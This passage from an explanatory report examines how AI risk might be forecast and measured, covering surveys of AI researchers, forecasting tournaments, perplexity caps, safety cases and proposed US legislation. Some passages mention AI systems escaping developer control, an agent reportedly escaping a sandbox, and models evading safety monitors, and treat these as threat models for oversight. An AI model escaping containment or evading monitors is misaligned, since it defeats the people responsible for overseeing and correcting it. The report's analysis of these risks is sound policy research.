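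IMD's clock is more relevant to the Singularity than the Doomsday Clock, but its three main dimensions are all kinds of capability. If researchers found a reliable way to give AI systems good aims, none of those dimensions would move the clock back. IMD says laws could, though a law that isn't enforced may do little. When it explained the clock's latest move, IMD (2026) said the next one would probably depend less on another powerful model than on thresholds such as agents running continuously across several organisations with little oversight. That would at least connect the clock to what people allow AI to do.

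IMD says its clock doesn't predict a date, and it compares trying to predict one to betting on a lottery that may not have a winning ticket. It is therefore a mistake to extrapolate from the hands' movement of 11 minutes in the first 18 months, a rate that would bring them to midnight in the second half of 2028. Comparing IMD's 18 minutes with the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds is just as misleading, because midnight means something different on each clock. Neither organisation has a public rule for how far a given piece of evidence should move the hands, and LessWrong's readers had no such rule for their Funsday Clock either.

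### What AI researchers expect

A probability has a definite meaning, so it avoids some of these problems. The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the answers to four questions about disaster. Each participant received the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

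| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that it does so because humans can't control it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that it does so within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

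In the second result, the median answer was twice as high, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the groups were random samples of the same population. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind.

These medians have barely moved. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, even though respondents' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. That fall doesn't show that the world became safer in those fourteen months, because the 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, and a change in p(doom) may reflect only what people have learned. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024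 but had not released the results by October 2025.

Researchers also disagreed about whether faster progress helps. In the survey, 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 percent chose the current rate and 39 percent chose faster progress. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

### How wording and selection change the answers

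The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate the profession's concern.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think selection wasn't the main cause of the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to superhuman machines also gave a median answer of 5 percent, so enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because someone who has never thought about a danger may be especially likely to take a cue from the question.

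Research for a forecasting tournament found a much larger effect. The organisers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A change of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, because a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. That is probably right for many AI researchers, but the experiment suggests that some people have no stable number in mind before they are asked.

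Who answers can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave the audience at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, but the Harvard question also offered ranges instead of a blank space and was asked more than two years later.

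The newest survey questioned AI models instead of people. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learn from much of the same writing, including earlier surveys, and their answers are therefore far from independent.

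### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to get past first impressions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, is the one that supplied Clancy's figures on engineered pathogens. Besides debating the questions, participants could earn rewards for persuading others. They included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues give their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

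| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological specialists | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. These tournament figures look lower than those from the AI Impacts survey partly because they cover only extinction. The survey also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose all power.

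The intervals show how much a group's median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how far the whole group could be from the truth.

### Waiting until 2100 for a score

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers become known within months or a few years, so they can check their predictions and adjust their methods. They won't get that feedback on forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time for the decisions that matter.

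Over a short record, the worse forecaster can even get the better score. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a great catastrophe each year. Someone who always says zero is badly wrong, but there is a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) that 20 years pass without a catastrophe, and in that case they score better than someone who correctly says 2 percent every year.

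Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes two further problems. The first is that if a forecast of high risk persuades governments to act and the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster looks mistaken. The organisers could instead ask forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts, but that question can never be resolved once somebody does. The second is that rewards fail, because a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to people who already have that wealth.

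### Questions that resolve sooner

Conditional forecasting tries to connect the distant question to one that will soon have an answer. Forecasters look for a near-term event that would change their long-term estimate, and say in advance by how much. Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system escapes its developer's control and keeps running elsewhere for a month. Two invented forecasters might answer as follows:

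| | Worried forecaster | Relaxed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an escape | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 26% | 10.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 6% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk today | 10% | 1% |

The last row follows from the others. For the worried forecaster it is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6, or 10 percent.

An observer who trusts the two forecasters equally would start with the average of their estimates for 2100, which is 5.5 percent. If an escape happens, both forecasters raise their estimates. The observer also gives the more worried forecaster four times the weight of the other, because that forecaster had considered an escape four times as likely. Together, these changes raise the observer's estimate to about 23 percent. If 2028 ends without an escape, the estimate falls to about 3 percent. Either result gives the observer evidence about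 the forecast for 2100 more than seventy years before that date.

Most questions about AI are far less useful. If learning that researchers had published an unusually large number of AI papers would move the same worried forecaster only from 10 to 11 percent, then predicting the number of papers does little to help estimate the risk.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, a method for finding better forecasting questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each question's outcome would affect their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

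That is encouraging, but the study measured how much eight people expected to change their minds, and they might not do so. Different forecasters might also find different questions informative. Nobody can check the second and third rows of the table above, either. A forecaster could predict escapes very well and have no idea what they imply for the rest of the century. An escape that did little damage might even lower the risk by frightening governments into acting.

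### How have AI forecasts fared?

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, AI researchers thought a computer might need ten years to beat the best human players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in under two.

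More recently, AI researchers have often moved their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones to earlier dates, along with human-level AI. But for many tasks and occupations, they expected AI to take longer in 2023 than they had in 2016. The fact that researchers revised their forecasts also doesn't show that the new dates are right.

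In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its tournament against events and found that the forecasters had underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Experts also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. A single median for the whole panel would not show this disagreement.

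Superforecasters, who had expected the slowest progress on the Olympiad, seem to have adjusted their forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

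### Does being right about capability help with risk?

In the tournament's follow-up, participants who did well on the questions that had resolved were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others. Having foreseen rapid progress is therefore not evidence, on these results, that someone is also right about the danger.

This makes sense if we split the estimate in two. The risk by 2100 is roughly the chance that superhuman AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it destroys humanity if it does. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38 percent came from a 40 percent chance of arrival and a 0.95 percent chance of destruction. If recent progress convinced this person that superhuman AI was certain to arrive, the total would rise to 0.95 percent, still less than a third of the AI specialists' median. Most of the disagreement would be about the chance of destruction,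 and a mathematics competition gives almost no information about that.

Poor forecasts of capability can increase risk by delaying preparation. If protection takes ten years to build and everyone expects the danger to arrive later than it does, people will start too late. A long run of surprises is therefore a reason to worry about preparation, even if it provides little evidence about whether the machines will have good aims.

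Forecasts about safety itself would be better evidence on the second number. They could predict, for example, whether a particular kind of misconduct will turn up in released models next year, or whether a proposed safeguard will survive a month of expert attacks. A forecaster who kept getting these right would earn some trust in their forecasts of risk, but that record would cover only systems that people can control.

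### A shared map and a panel of judges

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus, has proposed breaking the large question into many small ones. For nuclear war, his example, forecasters would list the ways it could start, divide each into steps and estimate the probability of every step. Thousands of people could contribute, as they do to Wikipedia, and the site would give more weight to forecasters with good records. Together, the estimates would form a "probability map" of a small part of the future. Aguirre, whom Transpolitica quotes, admits that the map would contain large errors and blank areas, but thinks "a flawed map is much better than no map".

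One route on a map for AI might look like this, with invented numbers:

1. A leading company trains a superhuman system with harmful aims (50 percent).
2. The system tries to escape (20 percent, if the first step happens).
3. Nobody stops it in time (30 percent, if it tries).
4. The damage is permanent (10 percent, if nobody stops it).

The product is 0.3 percent. A map like this could help people judge a particular advance by showing which step it affects. Better monitoring that cut the third figure to 15 percent would halve the risk along this route. Forecasters could then debate that one figure, on which they might have evidence, and check separately whether the same advance made another route more dangerous.

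But errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates is 50% too high, the product is about five times too high. Forecasters can also leave out whole routes to the outcome, which makes the total too low. Yudkowsky made this complaint in 2013, when Christiano broke his argument into steps.

A second proposal is to have a panel of 15 recognised experts assess proposed solutions to AI alignment. For each solution, they would estimate the chance that advanced AI built with it would increase human flourishing, assuming nobody interferes maliciously. The solution would pass if their average estimate exceeded a threshold such as 75, 85 or 95 percent. Researchers could forecast when a solution would first pass and compare that date with the expected arrival of superhuman AI.

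This would give the field a definite target, though averaging is a poor way to find fatal flaws. If 14 experts say 95 percent and one says 5 percent, the average is 89 percent and the solution passes the 85 percent threshold. But the lone sceptic may have found a mistake that the others overlooked. A better panel would have to answer the sceptic's objection before voting. Even a unanimous panel could be wrong, since its members would probably have read the same papers and might overlook the same mistakes.

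### The practical hurdles

Sempere's remaining objections apply to nearly all these schemes. Forecasting works best with precise questions, but the important terms here are vague. His colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. "Existential risk" may mean extinction or the loss of most of humanity's potential, which nobody has a way to measure. Organisers can ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this costs more and bores the forecasters.

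Another workaround is to ask what a second group will predict a year from now, which resolves quickly but rewards people for guessing the opinions of others. Organisers can also give more weight to forecasters who have done best on short-term questions. Sempere calls this a "Faustian bargain", because skill over months may not carry over to decades. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month's news but could be disastrous for AI. Choosing the forecasters is also a problem, because Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters both have strong records, yet Samotsvety expects much larger changes from AI than the superforecasters did.

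Most forecasters are hobbyists. Platforms pay them little or nothing, and some scoring systems reward quick answers to many questions over careful work on one. Many good forecasters leave as their regular careers advance.

Even so, Sempere thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with the alternatives, such as deferring to prominent thinkers. He would like people to commission forecasts for particular decisions, as American intelligence agencies originally did. For example, a funder could ask forecasters whether a research programme will succeed before deciding whether to fund it.

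## Can a measure tell developers and governments when to slow down?

Many proposals for slowing AI would let developers make AI more capable only as far as they have shown their safeguards to be adequate. To apply this rule, developers need to measure both capability and protection. A system that can break into most computers may be acceptable in a building with no outside connections, while a much weaker one may be dangerous if anyone can download it.

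In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith divides the work into safety progress, a civilisation's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely; risk evaluation, its ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be; and capability restraint, its ability to hold development back when safety requires it. He pictures a range of capability that people can handle and a frontier set by the most capable systems so far. Safety progress widens the range, capability restraint keeps the frontier inside it, and people use risk evaluation to find out where both are.

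A measure only helps people evaluate risk, so even an accurate one may change nothing. A company that knows its next model will be too dangerous for its safeguards will still build it if it fears a rival too much to wait. However, strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that can halt development within a day can manage with rougher forecasts than one that needs six months.

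### One threshold from test to consequence

Company safety frameworks were early attempts to write down a rule for when to slow down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds.

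One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use such a weapon. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use the model with its safeguards removed. According to the model's system card, the plans scored 25 percent on average without the model and 63 percent with it, a 2.5-fold improvement.

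Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. But each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been from about 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). The company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and acted as if it had. It added filters to block answers that would help people make such weapons, made the model's files harder to steal, and then released the model.

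Crossing the threshold led to more protection rather than a slowdown, and something similar happened in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations that work in those fields have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic also no longer promises to pause on its own if its safeguards aren't ready.

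Two companies did slow down in late 2026, though for other stated reasons. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

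### A limit on how well AI predicts text

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that they don't propose a figure for this limit, or explain who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

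They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict an enormous body of data.

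A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of *N* tokens that the model hasn't seen before, let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. Then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every actual token a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity is e^(ln 8) = 8. A uniform guess among eight options has the same perplexity. So does a model that gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

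Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. This matters because the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Perplexity is difficult to compare across companies, however, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8. Another splits it in two and gives the pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/8, but the perplexity on it is 8 for the first model and about 2.8 (the square root of 8) for the second. Companies could solve this by measuring the loss per character on the same texts. Larsen,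 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could create a shared set of texts fairly easily.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

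His main objection is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal gives the figures:

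| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum. A company would therefore have a reason to stop if it crossed the cap, but couldn't assume that its model was safe if it didn't.

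In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of what the company achieved in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, though, so a cap would restrict more today.

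*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much a cap might slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap (1.3 to 2.9 years across that interval). The delay could be shorter, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other methods.

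Kaplan next objects that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would give a probability of zero to any word containing one, and a single such word would make the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require experts to read the company's training code and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

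He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The danger is plausible, but its size is hard to estimate. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to use as much reinforcement learning as they can, although a cap would free some computing power for more.

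Limits on computation would have a similar weakness. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many governments were basing their rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are what make AI more capable. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses that number to define the models it covers.

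Instead of a single cap, Kaplan wants companies to track how capable models are after all training, whether they can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers.

Any such limit has to allow for delays in testing and reacting. The capability score rose by about 2 points a month between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart. At that rate, if a company tests its models every three months and needs another month to react, capability could rise by 8 points between the last acceptable result and the halt. The company would have to set its limit at least 8 points below the level its safeguards can handle.

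### What would count as adequate protection?

Perplexity measures only capability, so OpenAI's plan to tie the first limit to monitoring needs a second measure. One candidate is Kaplan's test of whether models can evade monitors, and the UK AI Security Institute has already run tests of this type. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents working on the company's own systems, how much AI research the agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. These numbers would show whether oversight is keeping up with the agents' work, but not how much oversight is enough.

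A safety case addresses that question directly. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments that an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model can't cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer could argue that its controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to try to cause one.

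Suppose a developer claims that its model has less than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping unnoticed in a year. If the model might make ten attempts a year, each one must have less than about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The developer would need about 30,000 staged attempts without an undetected escape to establish this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone. The staged attempts would also have to be as sophisticated as real ones, which is hard to guarantee if the model can recognise a test. In practice, the developer would have to rely partly on other arguments, for example that a connection to the outside is too slow to copy out the model's files.

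A safety case addresses the right question, but the company that writes it usually wants to release the model. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a separate team to look for the weakest step in each case, and by refusing approval until the developer answers the team's objections.

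### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more ambitious scheme, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. The plan recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would first locate the chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so officials can control new supplies and trace existing chips through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that officials could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would move these to data centres that both countries can inspect, and install equipment to monitor what the chips are doing, which would take another year or two to develop.

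Both countries would then keep AI below a shared capability limit, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, with AI at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and set those systems to work on alignment. The safety case at this stage would rest on containment rather than on the systems' good intentions. Guards would search everyone who enters or leaves, connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and teams of people and AI systems would keep trying to break the security. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models to find out how good at hacking or persuasion a model would have to be to escape.

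Unlike a perplexity cap, Plan A measures both capability and protection, and includes a way to catch cheating. But its ceiling needs a reliable measure of capability, and undetected chips limit how long the ceiling can last. With 1.5 percent of a country's chips, a secret project would need about five and a half years for a training run that the whole stock could finish in a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would shorten these times. The treaty could also collapse before then, as the nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia did.

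### What Congress would have officials measure

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | What officials would have to measure | Main consequence |
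|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | How dangerous a model is, with no binding federal safety standard to compare it with | The government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Whether an advanced model is safe enough to release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The dangers that government evaluators find inside companies, and how fast capabilities are growing | The government could block models and limit the growth of capabilities |

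The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on how fast capability can grow, so it depends most on how capability is measured. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability grew by 22 points on Anthropic's index but barely at all when measured by pretraining loss. OpenAI could therefore have broken a limit based on the index while easily complying with one based on pretraining loss.

Most of that proposal's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun in June 2028. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

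### The case against pacing by measure

Opponents can point first to false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Of every 100 models, the test would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. Adding measures, as Kaplan suggests, catches more dangerous models but makes false alarms more common. If four independent tests each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, 34 percent of safe models will fail at least one.

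On these numbers, stopping after every alarm from the single test is still worthwhile if preventing a disaster does more than about twice as much good as a needless pause does harm (9.5/4.5 ≈ 2.1), which is surely true for an existential catastrophe. In practice, though, companies and governments may stop responding to true alarms after several false ones.

Pauses can also lead to deaths. If a more capable AI would have prevented even 1 percent of the world's deaths, about 310,000 more people would die during a six-month delay. Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but concedes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. It argues that the plan would still bring cures and very fast growth in the 2030s, without the most dangerous systems. That holds only if officials raise the ceiling when the evidence allows it, and they have a reason to hold back,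 because they will get far more blame for approving a system that causes a disaster than for delaying a cure.

Evasion is a problem for every measure. For example, a government that limited the computing power companies use to make AI more capable would have to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that counting everything an AI company does would prevent it from relabelling work to avoid the limit, but would also restrict its safety work. They propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capability research, even if some of that work is harmless. This is sensible if the aim is a firm limit, though by Goodhart's law companies would probably soon find the remaining exemptions.

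A perplexity cap would also let unused progress build up, much as a halt in training lets unused computing power build up. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods. A company could apply these methods quickly if the cap ended, or someone could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would do more good than harm, but they would prefer one that also limited research on pretraining methods.

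The hardest objection is that rivals may not take part. If the companies that accept a limit are six months ahead of the others, they lose their lead after waiting six months, and the limit no longer restrains the most capable systems. Existing frameworks already allow for this. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

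A shared measure could make it easier to slow down, because a company is more likely to wait if it can see that its competitors are waiting too. Each company could promise to keep its score below a limit as long as audits showed that the others were doing the same. But a company that suspects its rivals of manipulating their scores has little reason to keep such a promise, so the measure has to be hard to manipulate as well as a good guide to danger. Perplexity doesn't yet meet either condition, and a written safety case is even easier to manipulate.
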